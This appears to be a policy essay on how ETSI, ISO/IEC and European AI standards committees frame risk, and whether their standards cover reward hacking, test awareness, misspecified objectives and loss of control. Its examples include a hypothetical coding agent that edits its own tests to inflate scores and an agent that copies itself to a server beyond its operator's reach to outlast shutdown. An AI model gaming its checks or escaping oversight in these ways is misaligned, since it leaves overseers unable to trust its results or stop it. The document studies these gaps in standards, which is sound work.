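# How a standards body's home field shapes what it counts as AI risk

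## The standards bodies, where they came from, and the AI risks in question

A technical standard is a published document of agreed rules, definitions or test methods for common, repeated use, such as the dimensions of a plug's pins or the way a phone joins a network. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) come mostly from organisations that had spent decades working on telephones, office computing, electrical goods or factory controls. Their engineers brought ideas from those fields about what counts as a threat or a failure and how to show that a product is acceptable. It is unclear how well those ideas fit AI, because an AI system can do damage without an attacker or a broken part, by pursuing something that nobody wanted.

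### How a committee agrees on a text

Committees of experts write standards by consensus. The Directives of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on issues of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not need unanimity. A formal European Standard at ETSI begins with a proposal from at least four members. A technical committee drafts the text, national standards organisations hold a public enquiry, and then the countries vote. The draft passes with 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast, and the national organisations then withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with it.

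This gives a good deal of power to anyone who keeps objecting, and it probably makes an unfamiliar topic easier to drop than to argue about. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, reports that committees often struggled to agree even on which new AI projects to start and what they should cover, and that this caused delays.

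Standards contain both requirements and recommendations. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation. Under the drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), committees use it for an option that they consider particularly suitable, without ruling out the others (ISO/IEC, 2004). Whole documents can also be binding or non-binding in this sense. At ETSI, a European Standard or a Technical Specification contains "normative" provisions, which count for conformity, while a Technical Report contains only "informative" material. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that ISO and IEC use "technical specification" slightly differently, for a precursor to a full standard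 where much is still uncertain. A committee can therefore discuss a risk at length in a technical report without requiring anyone to address it.

### The bodies and their AI committees

ETSI descends from Europe's state telephone monopolies. The administrations that held those monopolies were the original members of CEPT, the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, which created ETSI in 1988 and moved all its telecommunications standards work there. The committee behind the GSM mobile phone standard followed a year later, according to ETSI's *History*. Companies, universities and public authorities join ETSI directly, and it now has more than 900 member organisations. When they vote on ETSI's own standards, each member has between 3 and 29 votes. A company's votes increase with its turnover from ETSI's home field, electronic communications and related technology,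 so a manufacturer with more than €8 billion of such turnover has 29 votes and a university has 3. However, only national standardisation bodies vote on work that the European Commission has formally requested.

ETSI launched a group on securing AI in 2019. It became a full technical committee, TC SAI, in October 2023 because groups of the earlier kind may not take on work requested by the Commission (ETSI, 2023). The committee's web page, *TC SAI*, lists four areas of work: defending AI systems from attack, countering threats that come from AI, using AI for defence, and the societal aspects of security and safety.

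ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national bodies. They set up Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) for information technology in 1987. In 2017, JTC 1 proposed an AI subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Only countries are members, so an engineer from a software company takes part through a national delegation. *European standardization in flux*, a study by the University of Amsterdam political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, lists 51 participating and 26 observing members. Committee decisions require a simple majority of the participating members who vote, unless the ISO/IEC rules specify otherwise. SC 42 also advises other committees on AI. ISO's list of committees with access to SC 42's documents includes those for nuclear instrumentation, cinematography and lifts.

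CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, date from 1961 and 1973. Their members are also national bodies, and they developed alongside the European market in goods. In June 2021 they created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which experts join by applying through their national body, according to the European Commission. JTC 21 has the most openly political brief of all the AI committees. Its official scope, as reproduced by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, is to underpin "primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". It may also adopt SC 42's standards where they fit. More than 1,000 experts take part, many of them from large technology companies, and Hennessy and Mügge report that civil society groups complain these companies have captured the process.

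The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society formed in 1963 when two American engineering societies merged. Engineers can join its Standards Association and vote on standards as individuals, though companies vote instead in some projects, and countries have no vote. The IEEE has worked on AI standards longer than the other bodies here. Its Computer Society has an Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, and a separate family of IEEE standards deals with ethics in system design. One of these, IEEE 7001 (2021), defines five measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Pouget and Zuhdi liked the detail but pointed out that the levels aren't tied to risk, so a developer cannot tell which level a product needs.

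Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the circuit that halts a press when a hand enters it. The two most relevant committees here are made up of national members. IEC's SC 65A, part of the committee on industrial measurement and control, maintains the general standard, IEC 61508, and an ISO subcommittee for road vehicle electronics maintains its automotive counterpart, ISO 26262. Under IEC 61508, an engineer assigns each safety function one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk if it fails, and the level determines the measures to take. These committees came to AI through SC 42, which in April 2020 approved a project on three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function guarding a machine that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. SC 42 later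 invited SC 65A to comment, and in 2023 it approved a joint working group, subject to SC 65A's agreement. The home field here is therefore already mixed, and information technology people run the meetings because SC 42 has the administrative lead.

Hennessy and Mügge also counted the AI standards that three of these bodies had published or had under way on 1 November 2025: 82 at SC 42, 56 at ETSI and 40 at JTC 21. The figures are approximate and not fully comparable. ETSI's figure comes from a keyword search across at least 15 groups, not from TC SAI alone, and most of the 56 standards concern telecoms, networks and cybersecurity. About 20 of SC 42's projects also appear in JTC 21's programme, so adding the three totals would count some work twice.

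### Why the EU AI Act matters to them

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, such as those that interact with people, and places no obligations on most others. The heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance in medical devices or education. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Compliance was to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The legal text is deliberately general. For example,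 it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but does not specify how. Standards are supposed to supply this detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, and 31 of JTC 21's 40 projects are meant to become harmonised standards, the kind that a European body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Joint Research Centre points out that a document containing only guidance cannot have this effect. For a company selling in Europe, the requirements that JTC 21 writes with the word "shall" are therefore close to legal requirements.

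### Four risks that need no attacker

AI alignment researchers worry about a kind of risk that the older standards had little reason to consider. An alignment-relevant risk is the risk that an AI system itself pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, even without an outside attacker. Four terms cover the cases that matter most for standards.

A *misspecified objective* is a goal or scoring rule that fails to capture what people wanted. For example, a company that trains a video recommender to maximise viewing time may get a system that keeps people up late with videos they regret watching.

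*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests edits the tests. It overlaps with objective misspecification, since most reward hacking exploits some flaw in the scoring. But a misspecified objective is a defect in what people wrote down, so an inspector might find it on paper. Reward hacking is something the system does, and finding it requires examining the system's behaviour, because scores can look good even when the system is reward hacking.

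*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under evaluation, which can change its behaviour. An agent might leave a stray password alone because the scenario looks like a safety test, then use the same password in ordinary work. Test awareness makes test results less reliable as evidence, though it is not itself a wrong goal. This should concern standards bodies in particular, because much of their work assumes that a product behaves the same way in testing as in use.

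*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to a server that its operator cannot reach and keep running there after the operator shuts down the original. Any of the other three can contribute to it, but it can also result from bad engineering alone.

### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

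The hypothesis is that a committee's inherited ideas of threat, failure and conformity decide which of these risks its members recognise and write into their standards. A security engineer starts by asking who the attacker is. A functional safety engineer asks which specified function might stop working, and someone who certifies products asks what a laboratory can measure. None of them has an obvious category for the coding agent that edits its own tests, because there is no attacker, every component works, and the measurements are excellent.

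Gaps in a committee's coverage would support the hypothesis if they could be traced to specific wording in definitions carried over from its older standards. Stronger support would come from two committees that had the same legal mandate, similar members and the same dates but still covered different risks. A committee that dealt directly with a risk foreign to its field would count against the hypothesis, as would one whose coverage changed when a new law or new members arrived while its methods stayed the same. Identical gaps across all the bodies would also be a problem for it, because they would suggest a common cause, perhaps only that the bodies did much of the drafting before people outside AI research had heard of these behaviours.

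There are already reasons to doubt the home-field explanation. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers build into many different products. Something like test awareness is most likely to appear in these models. If JTC 21 says little about it, the terms of the request may explain that better than habits of thought from product safety. Some of the same people sit on both SC 42 and JTC 21, yet the Joint Research Centre's analysts see a fundamental difference between the organisational risks that ISO/IEC work tends to address and the risks to individuals that JTC 21 has to cover. Membership alone doesn't easily explain this difference, but the home field or the law could. Because there are so few bodies, and field, mandate and membership are tied together in each, comparing them is unlikely to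 isolate the effect of the home field.

A document may name a risk, cover it only through a general clause, or leave it out of scope. Naming a risk doesn't require the researchers' vocabulary, so a clause about systems that achieve high scores without performing the task would count as naming reward hacking. A general clause might instead require providers to identify all foreseeable risks. Providers who know about reward hacking can list it under that clause, but those who have never heard of it can leave it out and quite possibly still pass. A risk is out of scope if no clause extends to it or if a definition excludes it. For example, if a document defines a threat as requiring somebody to exploit a weakness, then even a very damaging failure is not a threat when the model goes wrong by itself.

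Most of the arguments will be about the general clauses, since a charitable reader can fit almost any risk under a broad one. A fair test of whether a clause covers a risk in practice is whether an assessor could fail a provider for ignoring that risk.

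## Threat: ETSI and the attacker from outside

ETSI had a written procedure for finding threats long before it had an AI committee. It published the first version of this procedure, called threat, vulnerability and risk analysis (TVRA), in February 2003 as TS 102 165-1. A later version, ETSI's *Method and proforma for Threat, Risk, Vulnerability Analysis* (2006), came from TISPAN, a committee that dealt with the merging of telephone and internet services, and its keywords included "VoIP" (telephone calls over the internet). ETSI's cybersecurity committee now maintains the text, and the current version (ETSI, 2025) still lists charging fraud first among its examples of problems that security objectives should address.

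### How the analysis works

The method defines an asset as anything of value to the organisation, including equipment, people and information. A threat agent is an "entity that can adversely act on an asset", and a threat is such an agent's adverse action on an asset. A weakness counts as a vulnerability only if a threat can exploit it. ETSI took this definition of a threat from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, so the idea belongs to security engineers in general, not only to telephone engineers.

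The analyst's work runs roughly as follows:

1. Mark the boundary of the system and its attack surface, meaning the interfaces and data paths that somebody could attack. State the security objectives in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability.
2. List the assets, and assume that each has weaknesses until a check shows otherwise.
3. Match the weaknesses to threats. There are four families: interception, manipulation, denial of service, and repudiation, as when someone denies having sent a message.
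4. Identify the threat agents and rate the motivation and capability of each on five-point scales. A table turns the two ratings into a threat level.
5. Rate the difficulty of the attack by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment.
6. Combine difficulty and threat level into a likelihood from 1 to 3, then multiply it by an impact from 1 to 3.
7. Choose countermeasures by weighing costs against benefits, and repeat the analysis with them in place, because a countermeasure is a new asset with weaknesses of its own.

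Suppose a fraudster wants to alter a phone company's charging records. The attack takes up to a month (4 points) and needs an expert (6) with restricted knowledge of the system (3), moderate opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The total of 17 makes the difficulty "moderate". If the fraudster is "interested" but has "limited" capability, the threat level is moderate too, and the likelihood comes out as "possible", which is worth 2. With a medium impact, also worth 2, the result is

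risk = likelihood × impact = 2 × 2 = 4,

a "major" risk. Scores of 6 and 9 are "critical".

ETSI has since added AI to the method in several places, mostly as something that makes an attack like this one worse. For fully automated attacks, including AI-driven ones, the analyst may set motivation to "very high" by default, on the grounds that the software's sole purpose is to attack the system. In the example, this raises the likelihood to 3 and the risk to 6, which is critical. But the default assumes that somebody built the software to attack, whereas a coding agent that edits its own tests was built to write code.

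ETSI distinguishes the threat source, who wants the breach and benefits from it, from the threat actor, who carries it out. It defines both as people or organisations, but adds in a note that an AI can be "conceived as being both the threat source and the threat actor". Read literally, this covers an AI system that pursues a goal of its own, and it is the closest ETSI's method comes to naming an alignment-relevant risk. The note refers the analyst to an annex, which is a single informative paragraph about AI systems that modify their behaviour in operation. There ETSI advises the analyst to assess how likely such changes are and how they would affect the risk, but doesn't return to the idea of an AI as a threat source.

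### The AI threat ontology

The group that later became TC SAI adopted almost all of the method. In January 2022 ETSI published GR SAI 001, an ontology of AI threats (a structured account of the concepts and how they relate). Its successor is ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (TS 104 050, 2025). The two documents extend the list of threats and threat agents in TS 102 165-1, and each applies to AI "both as a threat agent and as an attack target".

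In the 2025 text, the ontology treats an AI agent as a special kind of threat agent, but only "when in adversarial mode". It differs from an ordinary threat agent in that it can also observe, react and learn. ETSI doesn't define adversarial mode, but the term seems to mean AI that people use in attacks, since the surrounding text is about such AI and describes AI as a characteristic of the attacker. The examples fit this reading. In one, criminals used voice-mimicking software to trick an energy company's employee into transferring $240,000.

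ETSI has counted attackers' use of AI as a risk from the start. Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI* reported that the new group would treat AI as a source of risk in itself, "e.g. when it is used to enhance other more conventional attacks". Seven years after the group's launch, ETSI's flyer *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the corresponding area of work as threats "where AI is used as the attack vector".

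ETSI's ontology groups attacks on AI by whether they make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Two of the failures it describes resemble ones that concern alignment researchers, but it lists only an attacker as their cause. The first occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward. ETSI warns that an adversary can tamper with the training environment so that the system learns an incorrect policy. A badly written reward has the same effect without an adversary. The second comes from backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model that otherwise performs normally. A model that can tell when it is being tested can behave in a similar way, though nobody has planted anything.

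The ontology's table of the people around a deployed system lists five classes: data owners, system and model providers, training data providers, consumers, and "outsiders", meaning anyone else able to influence the system's inputs. The examples of outsiders include "insider threats", and the table doesn't list the model itself.

ETSI does recognize some threats that need no attacker. It lists overconfidence in a model's predictions as a potential threat, as when a user assumes that an AI antivirus program will catch kinds of malware that were not in its training data. TS 102 165-1 puts biased data under "loss or corruption of information", next to deliberate data poisoning, and accepts that bias may be inherent in a source. The drafters could therefore include a fault that no attacker caused when they already knew it well, but they put it under the nearest existing heading, even where the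 fit was poor.

ETSI also limited how capable an AI it would consider. In 2022 it judged that AI with the full range of human cognition was probably "decades away at least", and confined the ontology to software that performs specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks. The 2025 version has the same passage. By then this description already fitted language models poorly, and it hardly fits an agent that takes an open-ended instruction and works out its own steps.

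The same engineers treat quantum computers differently. A large enough one could break much of today's encryption, and ETSI has a special rule for such slow-moving dangers. X is the time the data must stay secure, Y is the time needed to replace the protection, T is the time needed to build trust in the replacement, and Z is the time until someone can break the present protection. If X + Y + T > Z, the risk is critical now. If medical records must stay secret for 30 years, and the encryption takes 5 years to replace and another 3 to trust, a quantum computer that arrives in 35 years is already a critical risk. Analysts must apply this rule however far off the machine may be.

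ETSI was thus willing to plan for a machine that did not yet exist, a quantum computer that could break the encryption secure telecommunications depend on, but set general AI aside as unlikely. This is probably the best evidence for the home-field hypothesis in these documents. It isn't conclusive, because mathematicians had already published the algorithm a quantum computer would use, while nobody had an equally exact account of how a general AI would go wrong.

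### EN 304 223 and where it came from

ETSI has a separate standard for developers and operators of AI systems, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025 and published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its predecessor, the April 2025 technical specification TS 104 223, was based largely on British material. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article in the institute's magazine, traces this material to guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and to the British government's code of practice on AI cyber security. One definition in the European Standard still refers to "the voluntary Code". The UK in turn plans to update its code to match the standard, according to Wired-Gov.

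The text's home field is therefore national cybersecurity at least as much as telecoms. Narrow membership does not obviously explain its gaps, because ETSI reports that hundreds of organisations commented on the British documents, national bodies from more than 30 European countries gave feedback on the standard, and members of JTC 21 and SC 42 contributed. Most of the participants may still have been security specialists.

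The standard has 13 principles in five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
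| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Several of these titles, particularly the third and the twelfth, could have come from an alignment researcher, but the definitions narrow their meaning. ETSI treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity, and defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A misaligned system can meet this definition, because people did define some objective for it. But the standard has no term for an objective that a system acquired in training, or for the difference between the objective people wrote down and the one they intended, so an assessor has nothing to compare the system's behaviour with.

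The central provision on threats, 5.1.3-1, requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. It also recommends that their threat modelling address "AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set. Model inversion recovers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in that data. The list is open-ended but limited to attacks, and all three examples need a person to carry them out.

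Ignorance doesn't fully explain this choice. For the same principle, the drafters cite the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in their Hiroshima process in 2023, which lists models that copy themselves among the risks for developers to assess. They left this route to loss of control out of their own examples.

The scope clause also excludes academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them. This exempts a university laboratory that trains an agent to see whether it will deceive its supervisors. The standard still applies to a company that builds a model and uses it only internally, because the company counts as both developer and operator. The exclusion makes sense if harm begins with deployment. ETSI assumes this in the ontology, where a compromised model is harmless until somebody puts it, or another model built on it, into use. That assumption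 is reasonable for a poisoned image classifier stored on a disk, but an agent with network access can do damage during an experiment.

### Provisions that reach a misaligned system without naming it

Some of the security measures in EN 304 223 work whatever the cause of an AI system's bad behaviour. The best example is provision 5.1.2-6, which limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires, and requires a risk assessment before they are granted. A customer service agent without permission to issue refunds cannot issue a wrong one, whether a fraudster persuaded it to or it was trying to raise a satisfaction score. The provision uses "shall", so an assessor could fail a company for giving the agent more access than it needs. The provision helps less when the job needs wide access. A coding agent must be able to change code, and the developer decides whether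 it can also change the tests.

Two other binding provisions help in a similar way. Developers must manage the security risks of functions that a system doesn't need, and must keep development and model tuning in separate environments with minimal privileges. ETSI justifies the separation mainly as a way to confine training data, but it would also help confine an agent that misbehaved in training. Another provision requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand "AI system failure". The standard doesn't define the term. A charitable reader could count reward hacking as a failure, but a company could reasonably reply that a system with excellent scores has not failed.

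Operators must also log what the system and its users do, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends that they analyse the logs. The aim is to check that models "continue to produce desired outputs" and to find unexpected behaviour over time, "such as due to data drift or data poisoning". Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. Both causes lie outside the model's goals, and "continue" implies that the outputs were right to begin with. A model that learned to game its scoring in training will behave the same way from its first day in use, so a search for change over time won't catch it. The provision two places later, on sudden or gradual changes in behaviour, has the same limitation.

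The provision in between, 5.4.2-3, is the most interesting one for alignment. It recommends that developers and operators monitor the internal states of their AI systems. Alignment researchers study models' internals partly because a model's outputs may not reveal what it is pursuing, and a similar practice is surprising in a baseline security standard. But the recommendation applies only where monitoring would help against security threats or support future security analytics. ETSI also doesn't define "internal states", so ordinary technical monitoring might satisfy the provision.

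EN 304 223 covers reward hacking and loss of control only weakly, through general clauses, if coverage means that an assessor could fail a provider for ignoring the risk. The binding provisions limit the damage a misaligned system can do, but those that might reveal the misalignment are recommendations, so a company that never looks for it can still conform. The provisions on human oversight are partly binding, but they also don't specify what might cause a system to go wrong. None of the testing provisions deals with test awareness, and ETSI has put the method for assessing conformity in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

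### Whether the method can record a wrong goal

There is a simple argument that no amount of goodwill in applying these documents would be enough to cover harms without an attacker. In the TVRA method, risk is likelihood times impact. Likelihood depends on a threat level, which depends on the motivation and capability of a threat agent. Without a threat agent, there is no threat level and so no likelihood. For the video recommender that maximises viewing time, an analyst could record the viewers as stakeholders and rate the harm to them. But ETSI's form also has a section for threat agents, and the analyst would have nobody to enter there because nobody is attacking. The risk would therefore get no score and give no reason to pay for a countermeasure.

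ETSI could answer that the method was never meant to cover every kind of risk, since the text states that its metrics apply to systems under some form of cyber-attack and not to other risks, such as financial or environmental ones. That is a fair defence of the method but a weaker one of an AI threat ontology built on it, because anyone who relies on the ontology for a full picture of threats from AI will get only those that fit the method.

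The argument is also too broad. ETSI defines a threat agent as an "entity that can adversely act on an asset", which does not require intent and could include the AI system under analysis. Intent becomes a requirement only later, when the evaluator has to identify agents that "potentially want to launch an attack" and rate how much they want it. The argument holds for the recommender, because the system is doing what its developers asked and the fault is in the request. It is much less convincing for an agent that edits its tests or copies itself to another server, because that agent takes a definite action against a specific asset.

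### The insider reply

Security engineers have long dealt with insiders, such as an employee who uses a valid password to steal customer records. ETSI lists insiders among its threat actors, alongside hackers and physical intruders. Companies limit the damage by restricting each person's access and keeping logs, without having to work out what an employee secretly wants. On this view, an AI agent is another insider, and security engineers need only add it to the list of threat actors.

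ETSI's own tables support this reply. Suppose an analyst lists the coding agent as a threat agent and treats its editing of the tests as the attack. The attack takes less than a day (0 points) and requires expert skill (6), restricted knowledge of the project (3), no special opportunity (0) and standard equipment (0). The total of 9 puts it in the easiest class. If the analyst rates the agent's motivation as "indifferent", the lowest level, and its capability as "significant", the threat level is low. The likelihood still comes out as "likely", worth 3, because the attack is so easy. With a medium impact, the risk is 6, which is critical even though the agent has no hostility. But the analyst has to think of listing the agent, and little in the method suggests doing so apart from the note about AI as both source and actor.

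The reply also handles test awareness fairly well. Good behaviour in a test is a poor reason to trust an agent afterwards, just as a good job interview is a poor reason for a security department to stop monitoring an employee's access to sensitive records.

The analogy has limits. ETSI's motivation scale depends partly on whether the threat of prosecution would deter the attacker, and there is little reason to expect it to deter software. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw, while dishonest employees usually act alone or in small groups, although the method does account for many simultaneous sources of attack by raising the impact score. The most important limit is that the insider category covers disloyalty. It could include reward hacking and loss of control, but not the recommender with the badly chosen objective, which does what it was built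 to do.

In 2026 the security bodies began to address AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the British agency whose guidelines underlie EN 304 223 had called for sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents. Companies already use access controls and supervision to guard against untrustworthy staff.

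The evidence from ETSI itself is thinner. The programme of its October security conference included a talk by Scott Cadzow, the chair of TC SAI, called *EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI* (2026). It also included a session on what agents mean for attack and defence, where Terézia Mézešová of the security company ESET was to speak on *Adapting threat modeling for AI-driven threats* (2026) and Christian Horchert of CrabNebula on *Evaluating Agentic AI* (2026), with a subtitle about finding attack and defence "in the trace", the record of an agent's steps. Judging by the titles, agents are now a regular topic there, but they are still discussed in terms of attack and defence. TC SAI's web page lists four recent documents, which deal with AI computing platforms, incident reporting (in two parts) and harm from generative AI. ETSI does not appear to have published a standard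 that treats an organisation's own AI agent as a possible insider threat.

Another telecoms body has gone further, at least in its vocabulary. The security study group of ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, set up a focus group on agents. In a letter to the internet's standards bodies, ITU-T (2026) calls agentic AI a "first-order security and trust topic" and defines an agent as autonomous software that "interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions" on behalf of users. Engineers from ETSI's own field wrote this definition, which gives the software an intent of its own, so it is hard to argue that a telecoms background rules the idea out. Because the definition separates the user's goal from the agent's interpretation of it, an analyst can at least ask whether the two match.

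## Objectives: ISO/IEC JTC 1 and risk to the organisation

ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which does not require an attacker. An effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, so a bakery that expects to sell 1,000 loaves a day faces a risk of selling 700 and, in this sense, also a risk of selling 1,300. The objectives are those of the organisation that manages the risk. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) quotes ISO's companion definition of risk management, "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk", which also centres on the organisation rather than its products.

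This definition fits AI that goes wrong by itself better than ETSI's idea of a threat does. When a coding agent edits its own tests, the company's software turns out worse than expected. That is a risk under ISO 31000 whatever caused it, and the analyst doesn't have to treat the agent as an adversary. But the definition is so wide that the results depend mostly on the people who apply it, because they decide which objectives count and which uncertainties to write down.

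### ISO 31000 with additions for AI

SC 42 applied the definition to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document from February 2023. In *Risk management*, slides for an ISO/IEC workshop, Deussen (2022) explained that the document "adopts ISO 31000 entirely" and adds considerations specific to AI. The European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text. Many clauses simply apply the guidance in ISO 31000, sometimes with a few additions. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 makes an inventory of the AI it develops or uses, sets criteria for judging risks, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats them, and keeps monitoring the results.

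Some of the additions are perceptive. SC 42 warns that staff may lose expertise as they rely on AI for decisions, and that ready-made tools let people build AI systems without fully understanding them. It also notes that some AI systems adapt and optimise, "creating dynamic changes on their own", and gives this as a reason to keep risk management up to date.

SC 42 adds least to ISO 31000 where it could have warned that an AI system may pursue something other than the organisation's objectives. One table pairs each part of an organisation's internal context with advice for organisations engaged in AI, and for "strategy, objectives and policies" the advice is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". SC 42 comes closer in the clause on scope, where it recommends also considering "the objectives and purpose of the AI systems". An analyst could compare the two kinds of objective and look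 for conflicts, but SC 42 doesn't mention that they might conflict.

### The management system

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product behaves. Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, it contains mandatory requirements, worded with "shall", and companies can be certified against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts it word for word.

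The model comes from ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. All recent ISO management system standards share clause numbers, much of their text and their core definitions, so SC 42 inherited its definition of risk here. This version of the definition is only "effect of uncertainty". Objectives appear in a later requirement to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", where "its" refers to the organisation. A note adds that the organisation sets these AI objectives. The standard has no separate term for a goal that an AI system itself pursues.

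Quality managers know the working method as plan, do, check, act. Suppose a software company wants to run a coding agent under ISO/IEC 42001. In planning, it sets the objective that the agent should fix 80 per cent of reported bugs with all tests passing. Objectives must be measurable if practicable. The company then identifies risks to this objective and assesses their possible consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or modify a risk. It puts the controls into operation and checks the results through measurement, internal audits and a review by top management. If it finds a "nonconformity", a requirement it has not fulfilled, it must act by correcting the problem, looking for the cause, checking for similar problems elsewhere and, if necessary, changing the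 system.

The company must also write a statement of applicability, which ISO/IEC 27001 uses too. It lists all the controls the company considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. To prepare it, the company compares the controls it has chosen with the 38 in Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. The company may leave out a listed control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it, and it may add controls of its own.

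The statement of applicability must reflect every risk the company has identified, so missing a risk also distorts the choice of controls. For example, Annex A requires the company to keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and to decide when else to keep them. If nobody has thought of reward hacking, the company has little reason to log the agent's behaviour during training. The statement will still look complete, because it is consistent with the risk assessment.

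### What the annexes name

The controls in Annex A include AI policy, data quality, suppliers and a channel for staff to report concerns. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Annex C lists seven sources of risk and eleven objectives an organisation might have, including fairness, privacy, safety, robustness and accountability. Annex D explains how to combine the standard with others. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute, lists the same objectives and risk sources for the earlier guidance document.

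None of the annexes names misspecified objectives, autonomy or loss of control as a risk. The nearest wording is as follows.

| Risk | Nearest wording in ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | "Flaws in design" as a source of risk; advice to document why a system is needed and what its goals are | C; B |
| Reward hacking | Advice to make the evaluation of performance more complete and reliable | B |
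| Test awareness | Advice to assess performance in conditions as close as possible to real use | B |
| Loss of control | "Level of automation" as a source of risk; "usability and controllability" as a design consideration; advice to tell users how to override the system | C; B |

All of this is legally weak. Annex C is informative. Annex B is formally normative, but it consists of recommendations that a company has to consider and can then ignore without justification.

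The most revealing entry in Annex C, on machine learning, covers data quality and data collection but not what developers train the model to achieve. A video recommender trained on flawless data to maximise viewing time would raise no concern under this entry. The entry on the level of automation is a single sentence saying that automation can affect areas such as safety, fairness or security.

Annex B is more specific about attacks, naming data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion in two places. JTC 1 also includes the subcommittee that maintains ISO/IEC 27001, so the drafters had these examples readily available, and they were evidently willing to name particular technical problems in a management standard. This partly supports the home-field hypothesis.

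The gap is unlikely to be due to ignorance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Schuett cites on accident risks, described reward hacking in 2016, seven years before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. SC 42 also came closer to the subject in more technical documents. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety, has a heading on "vague specifications", and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems. SC 42 may have thought that a management standard was the wrong place for such detail.

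The inherited definition of risk also explains less than ETSI's definition of a threat does, because "effect of uncertainty" does not exclude an AI system with the wrong goal. SC 42 mainly took from general management the habit of letting the organisation decide the content.

### A system that beats its target

Suppose the coding agent is recorded as fixing 93 per cent of the bugs, against a target of 80, partly because it weakened tests that its repairs would otherwise have failed. Annex B suggests "success rates in resolving problems or in achieving tasks" as performance criteria, which is the kind of figure the agent has inflated. The annex includes advice for when a system cannot meet its criteria, but none for when it meets them suspiciously well. On paper the company has fulfilled its requirements, so it has no nonconformity to investigate, and top management sees a favourable trend.

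ISO's two-sided definition of risk could help here. The extra 13 percentage points are a deviation from the expected, so a risk manager who took the definition literally would want to know where they came from. The safety engineer's definition, which covers only harm, would give the manager no reason to ask. But the standard uses the phrase "risks and opportunities", and most managers would probably count an agent that beats its target as an opportunity.

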